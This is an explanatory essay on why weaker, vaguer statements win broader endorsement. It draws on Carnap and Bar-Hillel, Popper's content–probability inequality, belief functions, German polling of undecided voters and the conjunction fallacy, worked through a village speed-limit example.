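# Why vague statements win broad endorsement: how much a statement says and how many people accept it

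## What a statement rules out, and the different ways of being vague

People who disagree about details can often endorse the same general statement. Party manifestos, treaties, mission statements and many laws depend on this. Loose wording has well-known problems, and Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. American courts can strike down a criminal statute so vague that ordinary people have to guess at its meaning. Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by about one percentage point, and its question left real doubt about what a Yes vote would have mandated. But loose wording also has a reputation for bringing people together, since politicians who share a broad aim can sign a loose text and postpone arguing about how to carry it out.

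Whether loose wording wins broad endorsement, and why it would, are questions for political science and for the philosophy of science and of language. They are hard to answer until we separate the different things "vague" can mean. That takes a little logic, which is easier to follow with an invented example.

### Ten residents and a speed limit

Ten residents of a village are arguing about the speed limit on the road outside the school. The council will choose 10, 20, 30 or 40 mph. Seven of the residents have each settled on one limit, and the other three are each undecided between two. A resident's *live set* is the set of limits that resident has not ruled out.

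| Live set | Number of residents |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 |
| 20, 30 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 30, 40 | 1 |
| 40 | 1 |

A resident with 20 and 30 in her live set thinks that one of them is the right limit but doesn't yet know which. She does not mean that either would be acceptable.

### Allowed and excluded possibilities

Suppose somebody at the meeting says, "The limit should be 20 or 30." The sentence allows two of the four possibilities (20 and 30) and excludes the other two (10 and 40). In *Assertion Revisited*, the philosopher of language Robert Stalnaker starts from the idea that to say or think anything is to divide possibilities in this way. On his account, to assert something is to propose that the people in the conversation rule out any still-open possibilities in which the assertion is false.

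The possibilities that a statement excludes are its *content*, and a statement that excludes more has more content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the definition in symbols. If W is the set of all possibilities and s is a sentence, then

Cont(s) = {x in W : s is false in x}.

Stalnaker himself uses "content" for the allowed side. The choice makes no difference, because each side determines the other. Four possibilities can be divided into allowed and ruled-out sides in 2⁴ = 16 ways, so statements about the school road can have sixteen different contents.

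The definition goes back to the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. Their example is a census of three inhabitants that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possible complete descriptions. The sentence "a is female", where "a" is one of the inhabitants, holds in 32 of them and excludes the other 32. A sentence that gives the sex and age of two inhabitants holds in only 4 and excludes 60. A sentence that joins six alternatives with "or" holds in 63 and excludes only one.

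One statement entails another if the second allows every possibility that the first allows. The first then excludes everything that the second excludes, and perhaps more. Carnap and Bar-Hillel hold that, in any acceptable theory of information, the information in one sentence includes the information in another exactly when the first sentence entails the second. If one statement entails another but the second does not entail the first, the first is *stronger* and the second is *weaker*. Two statements are *nested* if either entails the other. In the table below, each statement entails all the statements under it.

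| Statement | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The limit should be 20. | excluded | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| The limit should be 20 or 30. | excluded | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| The limit should be at least 20. | excluded | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The limit should be 10, 20, 30 or 40. | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Counting what statements exclude doesn't always give a stable comparison, because the count depends on how finely someone has divided the possibilities. "At most 20" and "at least 30" exclude two limits each. If the council adds 5 and 15 mph to its menu, "at most 20" still excludes two limits, but "at least 30" excludes four, although neither statement has changed. Nested statements don't have this problem. "The limit should be 20" excludes everything that "at most 20" excludes, however many limits the council adds. Comparing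 statements that are not nested requires some way of weighting the possibilities, usually by probability. Karl Popper's claim that a statement's content increases as its probability decreases builds on this approach.

The statement in the bottom row of the table excludes none of the council's options. A statement such as "The limit should be 20 or it should not" excludes nothing on any menu. Logicians call it a tautology, and it has the least content a statement can have. Because it excludes nothing, every resident can accept it, whatever their live set. At the other extreme, "The limit should be 20 and it should also be 30" excludes all four limits, so by the definition it has the most content.

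Carnap and Bar-Hillel recognized that this looks odd but kept it anyway. A contradiction, they wrote, "asserts too much; it is too informative to be true." Others have found that hard to accept, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi responded with a theory in which only true sentences carry information in the strict sense. The older definition is more useful for studying who endorses what, since people endorse false statements as readily as true ones if they believe them. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that how much a statement excludes is separate from whether it is correct. If a caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend, "there will be 201 people" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, yet the false sentence is much more informative.

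### Four things that people call vague

All of this assumes that a sentence rules out the same possibilities for everyone who hears it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel made this assumption deliberately, treating the information in a sentence as fixed by the language and setting aside what a speaker meant to convey and what a hearer understood. That is a reasonable way to begin, but a villager who calls a proposal for the school road "vague" may be making any of four complaints, and only some of them fit this account.

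"The limit should be between 20 and 40", counting both ends, excludes only 10 and leaves three possible limits. It doesn't help the council much, but nobody at the meeting will misunderstand it. This is *underspecification*, which means saying little in a way that everyone understands alike. The economist Barton Lipman (2025) distinguishes it from vagueness proper in *Why is Language Vague?*. Saying that someone is over six feet tall is less informative than saying that he is six foot two, but it still picks out a definite set of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with three sisters in three cities who says that he is going to visit one of them. His listeners may want to know which sister he means to visit, but they understand what he said.

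*Ambiguity* does nearly the reverse. Suppose the speed limit is 20 on the road past the village's savings bank and 30 on the road along the river bank. A resident says, "The limit should match the one by the bank." The sentence has two exact meanings, one excluding every limit but 20 and the other every limit but 30, so neither is a weak statement. The meaning a particular hearer gives a sentence is that hearer's *reading*, and readings can differ without anybody noticing. In an example of Stalnaker's, a policeman tells a driver that his licence requires corrective lenses. The driver answers that he has contacts, meaning lenses, but the policeman takes him to mean influential acquaintances and replies that he doesn't care who the driver knows.

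The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that an ambiguous speaker can clear things up afterwards by saying which meaning she intended, without departing from the literal use of the word. She can't do this with "slowly" in "Cars should go slowly past the school." Most people would call 10 mph slow, and few would say so of 40 mph outside a school. Some speeds in between are neither clearly slow nor clearly not, and no further study of the road or the dictionary will settle which they are. This is *borderline vagueness*, the kind that philosophers usually mean by the word. In a 1902 dictionary entry, the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce defined a proposition as vague when, for some possible states of things, it is uncertain whether the speaker would have counted them as excluded or allowed. The uncertainty comes from the speaker's own unsettled habits of language,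 so a listener could not resolve it by knowing more.

So the sentence about going slowly has some content. It excludes 40 for nearly everyone and leaves the middle of the range open, though individual readers tend to settle on a cutoff of their own. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats "tall" as "taller than t", where the word does not fix the threshold t. It cites findings that people set such thresholds differently; for example, a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old differ on who counts as old. A parent and a delivery driver may well draw the line for "slowly" in different places. The same entry also describes a model in which learning that someone is tall eliminates no height and only makes the greater heights more probable than they were. On that model, "slowly" would exclude none of the four limits outright but would shift belief towards the lower ones. The two models give much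 the same result for four well-spaced limits, but the second shows that "what the statement excludes" is a simplification for words of this kind.

The hardest case is *abstraction*, the use of very general terms, as in "The limit should put safety first." The sentence sets no threshold, but that is only part of the difficulty. The cognitive scientists call a term such as "intelligent" multidimensional because it leaves open which qualities count and how to weigh them, and "safety" seems to be the same. One resident may be thinking of how badly a car would injure a child, and take the sentence to exclude limits of 30 and 40. Another may be thinking of collisions in general, including those that happen when impatient drivers overtake, and take it to exclude 10 and 40.

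Generality alone would not produce this. "Prime number" is general but has no unclear cases, and "child" covers both boys and girls without misleading anyone. If "safety" were general in that way, the sentence would only be weak, like "at least 20". In practice, an abstract sentence can be both weak and open. It may exclude only one or two limits on any given reading, and the readings may also differ. A resident who thinks all four limits are safe enough will take it to exclude nothing. To find out how weak and how open a sentence is, one would have to ask its readers, because the wording doesn't show it.

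Scholars disagree on how to draw these distinctions. The philosopher Israel Scheffler, in *Vagueness*, found little or no agreement even on how vagueness, ambiguity and generality relate to one another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts vagueness in word meaning as a form of ambiguity whose competing meanings are close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall", whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia keeps the two apart. Ordinary usage is looser. People call American policy on Taiwan "strategic ambiguity", though it mostly consists of declining to specify. Dong and colleagues found that researchers measuring these properties use "ambiguity", "vagueness", "specificity" and "concreteness" for much the same concept.

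They also distinguish between a single reader who is unsure what a text implies and several readers who are each sure but disagree. This distinction cuts across the labels and is probably more useful than any of them. The resident who can't tell whether "slowly" permits 30 knows that there is something to clear up, but two residents who have each confidently drawn the line in different places do not. A sentence has *interpretive flexibility* if different people can read it differently. Ambiguity, borderline vagueness and abstraction can all make this possible, but underspecification, in the strict sense, cannot.

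### Two explanations of broad endorsement

Suppose a resident who is certain of 20 and a neighbour who is certain of 30 have both signed the same sentence about the school road. This could have happened in two ways.

If one person thinks the limit should be 20 and another thinks it should be 30, both can accept the statement "The limit should be 20 or 30" because it says less than either of their own views. They agree only that the limit should not be another number, such as 10 or 40, and both can see that the choice between 20 and 30 is still open.

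Or the sentence may be "The limit should match the one by the bank." The two neighbours may then both endorse it because each reads it differently, and each reading may be as strong as that neighbour's own view. Both readings exclude 10 and 40, so the neighbours agree on no more than before, but neither thinks the sentence leaves the choice open.

A list of signatures looks the same in both cases, but the cases differ once somebody asks the speaker what she meant. If she said "20 or 30", she can only repeat herself, so neither neighbour has a reason to withdraw. If she said "the bank" and then explains that she meant the river bank, the resident who wants 20 will take his name off.

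## Popper on content and probability

"The limit should be 20 or 30" is more likely to be true than either neighbour's view, because it rules out less. The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) drew major conclusions from this relation between content and probability. He set it out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in the 1930s, and returned to it in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963).

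Popper held that a scientific theory must exclude some observations, so that someone could in principle show it to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how he contrasted Einstein with Freud. Einstein's theory of gravity gave a definite figure for how far starlight would shift as it passed the sun, which the astronomer Arthur Eddington could check during the 1919 eclipse. Psychoanalysts could use repression to explain why one man drowns a child and sublimation to explain why another dies saving one. Popper thought that fitting every case, which made their theory seem strong, was its main weakness.

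Popper also treated falsifiability as a matter of degree. If a circle represents everything that could happen, a theory excludes a slice of it, and a wider slice means more ways for the theory to fail. Popper called the observations that a theory excludes its *empirical content*. This is slightly narrower than its content, which is all the possibilities it excludes. His example is the claim that some Latin formula, properly pronounced, cures all diseases. The claim has content because it excludes every possibility in which no such formula exists. But nobody could try every formula, so no observation would refute the claim, and it has no empirical content.

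### The inequality and its proof

Popper's example is a weather forecast. Let a be "It will rain on Friday", let b be "It will be fine on Saturday", and let ab be the forecast that joins them. With Ct for content and p for probability, he wrote:

Ct(a) ≤ Ct(ab) ≥ Ct(b)

p(a) ≥ p(ab) ≤ p(b)

The content half holds because the joint forecast is wrong whenever either part is wrong, so it excludes everything that a excludes and everything that b excludes. The probability half takes two lines:

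p(a) = p(ab) + p(a and not b), because a rainy Friday comes before either a fine Saturday or one that is not fine.

p(a and not b) cannot be less than 0, so p(a) ≥ p(ab).

The same proof works for b. Suppose that a forecaster gives the four combinations these probabilities:

| | Fine on Saturday | Not fine on Saturday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain on Friday | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| No rain on Friday | 0.3 | 0.1 |

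Rain on Friday then has a probability of 0.6, a fine Saturday 0.5, and the two together 0.2. Another forecaster who thinks Friday's rain will clear the air might put the joint forecast at 0.45, but anyone who keeps the same figures for the single days has to put it at 0.5 or less. A joint forecast is exactly as probable as its first part only when the second part adds nothing, as in "It will rain on Friday, and it will rain at some point this week."

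The proof uses only the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives add up. It shows that a stronger statement is never more probable than a weaker one that it entails. Popper called the result trivial and was annoyed that people still found it paradoxical after thirty years.

### Putting numbers on content

Carnap and Bar-Hillel used the same relation to measure content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their two measures, which amount to:

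cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

The value of cont is the total probability of the possibilities that a statement excludes. The value of inf is in bits, and it goes up by one each time the probability halves. For the forecasts above:

| Forecast | p | cont | inf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain on Friday or fine on Saturday (or both) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Rain on Friday | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
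| Fine on Saturday | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Rain on Friday and fine on Saturday | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.32 |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted both measures because each adds up under different conditions. The conts of two statements add up when the statements exclude no possibility in common. "Rain on Friday or fine on Saturday" excludes only a Friday without rain followed by a Saturday that isn't fine, which has a probability of 0.1. "Rain on Friday or not fine on Saturday" excludes only a Friday without rain followed by a fine Saturday, which has a probability of 0.3. Together the two statements amount to "Rain on Friday", whose cont is 0.4.

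When two statements are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the other, the inf of both together is the sum of their infs. If a coin is fair, "The first toss will be heads" and "The second toss will be heads" carry one bit each. The claim that both will be heads has a probability of 1/4 and carries two bits. Its cont is only 0.75, although each single claim has a cont of 0.5, because both single claims exclude the case of two tails and adding their conts would count that case twice.

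All these figures depend on the starting probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version starts by treating every complete description of the world as equally probable. Popper thought any such choice was partly arbitrary, at least for measurable properties such as height. Nested statements keep their order whatever starting probabilities we choose.

### Universality and precision

Popper described two ways to add content to a law. He compared four possible laws about closed orbits, bearing in mind that a circle is a special kind of ellipse:

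- All heavenly bodies move in circles.
- All planets move in circles.
- All heavenly bodies move in ellipses.
- All planets move in ellipses.

The law that all heavenly bodies move in circles entails three weaker laws: all planets move in circles, all heavenly bodies move in ellipses, and all planets move in ellipses. Changing "heavenly bodies" to "planets" reduces the law's *universality*, because it then covers fewer things. Changing "circles" to "ellipses" reduces its *precision*, because it then allows more orbits. A comet on a long elliptical orbit would refute the claim that all heavenly bodies move in circles, but not the claim that all planets do. A planet on such an orbit would refute both. "All planets move in circles" and "All heavenly bodies move in ellipses" do not entail each other, because the first is more precise and the second more universal.

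A principle that applies to every case is a strong statement, although people often call a principle "general" when they mean that it commits nobody to much. "Every road in the village should have a limit of 20" entails "The school road should have a limit of 20", and anybody who wants 30 on even one road has to reject it. "Every road in the village should have a sensible limit" is just as universal, yet it would probably pass without a vote. The word "every" makes it harder to accept, but "sensible" makes it easy, because that word is imprecise and different residents may also read it differently.

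Many pairs of theories can't be compared by entailment, so Popper added a rougher test, counting the observations needed to refute each theory. Three points fix a circle, so a fourth can refute the claim that an orbit is circular. A parabola takes four points to fix and a fifth to refute, and an ellipse takes five to fix and a sixth to refute. The circle hypothesis is therefore easier to refute than the parabola hypothesis, although neither entails the other. Popper thought that the astronomer Johannes Kepler owed some of his success to starting with circles, because that hypothesis was easy to refute and so gave him a clear negative result to build on.

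### Why Popper would not aim at high probability

Popper argued that scientists cannot aim at both growing knowledge and high probability. As knowledge grows, scientists who once knew only *a* come to know *a* and *b*, so their theories gain content and become less probable. Newton's theory unified those of Kepler and Galileo, and Einstein's later superseded Newton's. In Popper's view, each new theory was less probable than the ones it replaced because it was more informative. A scientist who cared only about probability would do best to assert tautologies, which have a probability of 1.

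The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper valued content because it makes a theory testable, and that he also wanted theories to come close to the truth. He wrote in a footnote that a theorist chooses the hypothesis most worthy of further criticism, which he distinguished from accepting it. He did not advise anyone to believe improbable theories. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that evidence ever gives us grounds to think a theory is true or even likely. A theory that survives severe tests earns what he called *corroboration*, which he insisted was not a probability. His advice was for people deciding which hypotheses to work on, and a villager deciding which statement to sign may reasonably care more about whether it is true.

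Content cannot be the only aim, since a contradiction has the most content. Popper tried to define a further aim, *verisimilitude*, or closeness to the truth. Roughly, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without any extra false ones, or fewer false ones without losing any true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller, who had been Popper's research assistant, independently showed that no false theory can meet this condition by adding content.

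To see why, suppose in the weather example that Friday turns out dry and Saturday fine. Both "Rain on Friday" and "Rain on Friday and fine on Saturday" were wrong, though the second seems closer to the truth because it got Saturday right. But the second also has a false consequence that the first lacks, the joint forecast itself, so Popper's definition cannot rank it higher. Popper accepted the criticism. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed instead to value truth and content together.

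### Probability after the evidence comes in

One reply to Popper is that scientists care about how probable a theory is given the evidence. The inequality still holds for any single body of evidence, but it does not compare a statement's probability before and after new evidence, or rank two statements when neither implies the other.

Suppose that on Thursday a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to the cautious claim that there will be some sunshine on Sunday, and only 0.2 to the claim that Friday will be wet and Saturday fine. If Friday is wet and Saturday is fine, then by Saturday evening the claim about those two days is practically certain, while the claim about Sunday may still have a probability of 0.7. Similarly, an astronomer who predicts an eclipse to the minute excludes almost every minute of the year, yet her prediction is safer than most forecasts of a sunny afternoon.

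However, evidence cannot make a statement more probable than its logical consequences. An eclipse at some time on the predicted day is still at least as probable as an eclipse at the predicted minute. So the reply shows that a theory can have a great deal of content and also be highly probable on the evidence, which seems enough to answer anyone who thinks scientists should avoid probable theories. But it doesn't explain why scientists would ever prefer predicting the minute to predicting only the day. Popper was right that they must want content as well as probability to do so.

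Popper also argued that evidential support and high probability are different things. Whiting (2014), in *Applying Popper's Probability*, retells his example of a fair die. The probability of a six is 1/6. Learning that the number is even raises it to 1/3 and lowers the probability of any other result from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports a six, but a six is still less probable than some other number. Popper concluded that probability could not be the measure of how well a theory has stood up to testing. A defender of probability can answer that evidence may raise a probability without making it high, so the example involves no conflict.

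He also made a much stronger claim, that in an infinite universe every universal theory has a probability of zero. If this were true, the reply from evidence would fail for scientific laws, because evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero. Popper reasoned that a law covers infinitely many cases, each with a probability below 1, and that multiplying these probabilities gives zero. Whiting points out that such a product need not be zero. If the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, each of the form 1 − 1/n², the product is 1/2. Popper also had to assume that the cases are independent, so that a law's past successes would not make its next success more likely. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist who wrote on the theory of probability, held instead that confidence in a law's predictions grows as they succeed. The stronger claim looks doubtful, but the inequality does not depend on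 it.

### What to count as content

Philosophers also disagree about whether a statement's content includes everything it entails. *Logical Content and Its Malcontents* (Miller, 2023) argues that it does. Miller defines a statement's content as the set of all statements that follow from it, whereas Carnap and Bar-Hillel define content by the possibilities the statement excludes. When one statement entails another, both definitions agree on which has more content. Miller prefers his definition because he finds it hard to believe that what a person asserts is the set of situations in which the assertion is false.

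His critics complain that this adds irrelevant material to every statement's content. "It will rain on Friday" entails "It will rain on Friday or be fine on Saturday", and any other statement could replace the part about Saturday. The philosopher Ken Gemes objected that relativity theory would then share content with any crackpot theory, since each entails that at least one of the two is true. Alberto Mura pointed out that, by the same reasoning, "Napoleon was defeated at Waterloo" would share content with a statement of Chicago's population in 1990.

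Miller replies that "a or b" is equivalent, in classical logic, to "if not b, then a". Someone who forecasts rain on Friday without qualification is forecasting it whatever Saturday is like, so she is committed to rain on Friday if Saturday is not fine. That is all "it will rain on Friday or Saturday will be fine" means. He admits he does not know whether this rewording works for statements about the past, such as the one about Napoleon. He also argues that excluding "or" sentences requires a firm line between simple and compound statements, and that a change of vocabulary can move that line.

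The broad definition seems better for deciding who can endorse what, because a definition that excluded "or" sentences would exclude "20 or 30", which is the neighbours' common ground. But Gemes's complaint shows that almost any two opinions have some common ground of this kind, so finding a sentence that both sides accept is not much of an achievement by itself.

Danny Frederick and Timothy Williamson raised a different objection, that nobody can foresee everything a theory entails. Popper had noted that Newton's theory entails the falsity of Einstein's, which Newton could not have known. Miller answers that these consequences belonged to the theory all along. He compares the ones people have noticed to the part of a country that a particular explorer can reach. This is a fair answer if the question is what a theory contains. But people who endorse a theory usually know only some of its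 consequences, and they can sincerely accept it while rejecting a claim they haven't realized it entails.

The probability of a statement is different from the number of people who believe it. Popper assigned a probability of zero to Newton's theory, which excludes an enormous range of possible events, yet by his own account nearly every philosopher before Einstein was convinced of it. Hardly anyone believes that there is a Latin formula that cures all diseases, although no observation could refute the claim. Neither case conflicts with Popper's inequality, which concerns only probability. Drawing a conclusion from the inequality about the number of believers requires the further assumption that people who accept a statement also accept what follows from it.

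## Why weaker claims are accepted by more people

An argument much like Popper's works for numbers of believers. Under four conditions, weakening a claim never loses it a supporter.

The fraction of a group that endorses a statement is its *acceptance share*. The conditions are:

- *Consistency.* A person accepts a claim if it allows every possibility in her live set, and not otherwise.
- *One reading.* Everyone takes the sentence to exclude the same possibilities.
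- *Fixed beliefs.* Hearing the statement doesn't change anyone's live set.
- *Honest reporting.* People endorse the claims they accept and no others.

A resident is undecided between 20 and 30 mph for the school road. If she is consistent, she accepts both "The limit should be 20 or 30" and "The limit should be at least 20", because each allows both of the limits she is considering. She doesn't accept "The limit should be 20", because for all she knows the right limit is 30. But she doesn't think it false either, and she might vote for 20 while still unsure.

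### The proof

Suppose one statement, which allows the set of possibilities A, entails another, which allows the set B. L is a resident's live set, and ⊆ means "lies inside".

1. A ⊆ B, because entailment means that B contains everything in A.
2. If a resident accepts the stronger statement, then L ⊆ A, by consistency.
3. So L ⊆ B, and she accepts the weaker statement too.

Everyone who accepts the stronger statement therefore also accepts the weaker one, so the weaker one's acceptance share is at least as high. The proof also uses the other conditions. All residents read each statement the same way, so A is the same set for everyone, and so is B. Each resident's beliefs are fixed, so L is the same whichever statement she hears. Residents also report honestly, so their endorsements match what they accept.

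In the village the numbers run as follows:

| The limit should be ... | Limits excluded | Residents who accept | New supporters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 | 3 | the three certain of 20 |
| 20 or 30 | 2 | 7 | two undecided between 20 and 30, two certain of 30 |
| 20, 30 or 40 | 1 | 9 | one undecided between 30 and 40, one certain of 40 |
| 10, 20, 30 or 40 | 0 | 10 | one certain of 10 |

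Everyone who accepts a statement in this table also accepts every statement below it. The totals alone would not show this, since a total can also rise when some supporters leave and more join.

Weakening a statement can also leave the share of people who accept it unchanged. In this village, every weakening gains at least one supporter, but only because at least one resident is certain of each limit. If the resident who is certain of 10 moved away, the weaker statement "10 or 20" would get the same three supporters as "20".

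The same result holds under a looser test than consistency, which may seem too strict because people rarely rule things out as firmly as the live sets suggest. Suppose each resident accepts any claim she considers at least 90% probable. By Popper's inequality, if she accepts a claim, she also accepts any weaker claim that it entails. Residents may even have different thresholds, provided each applies her own to every claim.

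### Statements that are not nested

The proof compares only nested statements. When two statements aren't nested, the one that excludes fewer limits can have fewer supporters. "The limit should be 10, 20 or 40" excludes only 30 and gets 5 supporters, while "The limit should be 20 or 30" excludes 10 and 40 and gets 7. Five of the ten residents have 30 in their live sets, so they cannot accept a statement that excludes it.

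With four limits to choose from, it is easy to list every statement. The list omits the contradiction, which nobody accepts, and gives the number of supporters in brackets.

| Limits excluded | Allowed limits (supporters) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 (3); 30 (2); 10 (1); 40 (1) | 1.75 |
| 2 | 20 or 30 (7); 10 or 20 (4); 20 or 40 (4); 30 or 40 (4); 10 or 30 (3); 10 or 40 (2) | 4 |
| 1 | 20, 30 or 40 (9); 10, 20 or 30 (8); 10, 20 or 40 (5); 10, 30 or 40 (5) | 6.75 |
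| 0 | 10, 20, 30 or 40 (10) | 10 |

Average support rises as the statements exclude less, and it could not fall in any village. If we pick a random statement that allows three limits and strike out one of the three at random, we get a random statement that allows two. The new statement entails the original, so it can't have more supporters.

However, a drafter doesn't choose at random. Replacing "20" with "10 or 40" excludes one fewer limit but reduces the number of supporters from 3 to 2. A drafter gains supporters by letting back in possibilities that people already have in their live sets. So a vague statement can be less popular than a precise one even if everybody meets all four conditions.

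### Why acceptance shares don't behave like probabilities

We can write the acceptance share as a formula. Let m(B) be the fraction of the group whose live set is exactly B. A statement that allows A gets the support of everyone whose live set lies inside A, so

share(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B ⊆ A.

For "20 or 30" the sum is m({20}) + m({30}) + m({20, 30}) = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7.

A function of this form is a *belief function*, the central idea of a theory that the statistician Arthur Dempster began and Glenn Shafer developed. They wanted to represent evidence that supports a set of possibilities without favouring any one of them, such as the testimony of a witness who saw that a traffic light was red or green but can't tell those colours apart. The weights m measure evidence in their theory and count people here, but the mathematics is the same.

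The probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims add up to the probability that one or the other is true, but the values a belief function gives them can add up to less than its value for the "or" statement. In the village, 3 residents accept "20" and 2 accept "30", but 7 accept "20 or 30". The extra two are undecided between 20 and 30, so they accept the "or" statement without accepting either part. For mutually exclusive claims, the share who accept the "or" statement is always at least the sum of the separate shares. It would equal the sum in every case only if every resident had settled on a single limit, which would make the acceptance share a probability.

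For the same reason, some residents may accept neither a claim nor its denial. Seven residents accept "20 or 30" and two accept "10 or 40". The resident who is undecided between 30 and 40 accepts neither, although one of the two must be true. It helps to count both the people who accept a statement and the people who have not ruled it out. The corresponding quantity for the second count in Dempster and Shafer's theory is *plausibility*.

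| The limit should be ... | Accept it | Have not ruled it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 or 30 | 7 | 8 |

A German opinion poll used the same arithmetic. In *Towards a Paradigmatic Shift in Pre-election Polling Adequately Including Still Undecided Voters*, Kreiss and Augustin (2021) worked with the polling institute Civey, which asked undecided voters before that year's federal election to name every party they were still considering. One week before the election, 533 of 4,730 respondents were still choosing between parties, usually between two. The largest group was undecided between the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens.

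For each party, Kreiss and Augustin calculated a minimum share from the voters who were considering only that party and a maximum share from all those who had not ruled it out. A voter undecided between the SPD and the Greens counts towards neither party's minimum, but she does count towards the minimum for a coalition containing both, just as an undecided villager counts towards "20 or 30". The ranges for coalitions were therefore narrower than those for single parties, and two possible three-party coalitions reached half of the seats even on the minimum figures. An ordinary poll either makes such a voter name one party or leaves her out, so its percentages add up but don't show her support for the coalition.

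The poll recorded intended votes, not beliefs, so it illustrates the formula but doesn't test the four conditions. Kreiss and Augustin (2023), in *Consideration Set Sampling to Analyze Undecided Respondents*, instead treated each combination of parties as a separate political position, with no logical connection to larger or smaller combinations. They found, for example, that a university degree helped to distinguish committed Green voters from those torn between the Greens and the SPD. This approach helps describe undecided people, but to count the supporters of a coalition or a loosely worded claim, we have to know which live sets lie inside which others.

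### The strongest claim that everyone accepts

Suppose the residents want a statement that all of them can sign. Let U be the union of their live sets, which contains every limit that at least one of them still considers possible. Everyone accepts the claim that the right limit is in U, because U contains each live set. Any other claim that everyone accepts must allow every limit in every live set, and therefore all of U, so the claim about U entails it. The claim about U is therefore the strongest claim that everyone accepts.

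When a new member joins, the group has to add her live set to the union. If everything in her live set is already there, the joint claim stays the same. Otherwise it becomes weaker. It can't become stronger, because adding to a set never removes anything from it. Here is what happens if the village forms its group gradually:

| Joining the group | Strongest claim that all members accept |
| --- | --- |
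| Three residents certain of 20 | 20 |
| Two undecided between 20 and 30 | 20 or 30 |
| Two certain of 30 | 20 or 30 |
| One undecided between 30 and 40 | 20, 30 or 40 |
| One certain of 40 | 20, 30 or 40 |
| One certain of 10 | 10, 20, 30 or 40 |

By the end, the joint claim excludes nothing. The order in which people join doesn't affect the final claim, but a single person can weaken it a lot. Without the resident who is certain of 10, the other nine could still say that the limit should be at least 20. Adding people does not in itself weaken the claim, since a thousand more who were certain of 20 could join without changing it.

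The undecided members weaken the claim as much as dissenters would. When two people join who both think that 20 may well be the right limit, the group's claim goes from "20" to "20 or 30". Those two might readily go along with 20 in a negotiation, but they don't yet believe that it is right, and a joint statement of belief can include only what every member believes.

If a group doesn't require unanimity, there may be no single strongest claim that it accepts. If a statement needs only four signatures, "20 or 30", "10 or 20", "20 or 40" and "30 or 40" all qualify. No single limit gets enough support, and none of these four statements entails another.

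The looser version of consistency causes a similar problem among one person's beliefs. Suppose a resident gives the limits 20, 30 and 40 a probability of one third each and accepts anything with a probability of at least 60%. She accepts "20 or 30", "30 or 40" and "20 or 40", but no single limit, so she has no strongest accepted claim to contribute to the union. The formula with m also fails, because it needs one live set for each person, and only the proof for nested statements still holds.

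The result that new members can never strengthen a joint claim also assumes that people's beliefs stay fixed. If one neighbour is undecided between limits of 20 and 30 and another between 30 and 40, their strongest joint claim is that the limit should be 20, 30 or 40. If they talk, and each has good reasons for what she has ruled out, they may both conclude that the limit should be 30. That joint claim is stronger than either neighbour's original view.

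### When more detail makes a claim more believable

Consistency is a substantial assumption about psychology. Even its looser version requires people's probability judgments to obey Popper's inequality. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether they do in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, and point out that the inequality holds for belief functions as well as for ordinary probabilities.

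In their best-known problem, Tversky and Kahneman described an invented woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second statement is stronger, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 85% of the students said it was more probable, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman called the *conjunction fallacy*.

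They then tried to get rid of it:

| Task | Participants | Judged or chose the stronger statement as the better one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the weaker one | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
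| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with statistics courses | 36% |

Experts in the subject made this error too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. When an unusual symptom appeared both alone and together with a typical one, the physicians ranked the pair as more probable than the unusual symptom alone 91% of the time on average.

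Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how probable a statement is by how well it fits what they know. "Feminist" fits Linda, so adding it makes the whole statement seem a better match. Adding a plausible cause can have a similar effect. Participants read about a suspect, Mr. P., a businessman with a smuggling conviction. Some considered whether he had killed an employee, and others considered whether he had done so to stop the employee from talking to the police. In the first group, only 23% ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P.'s being a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second.

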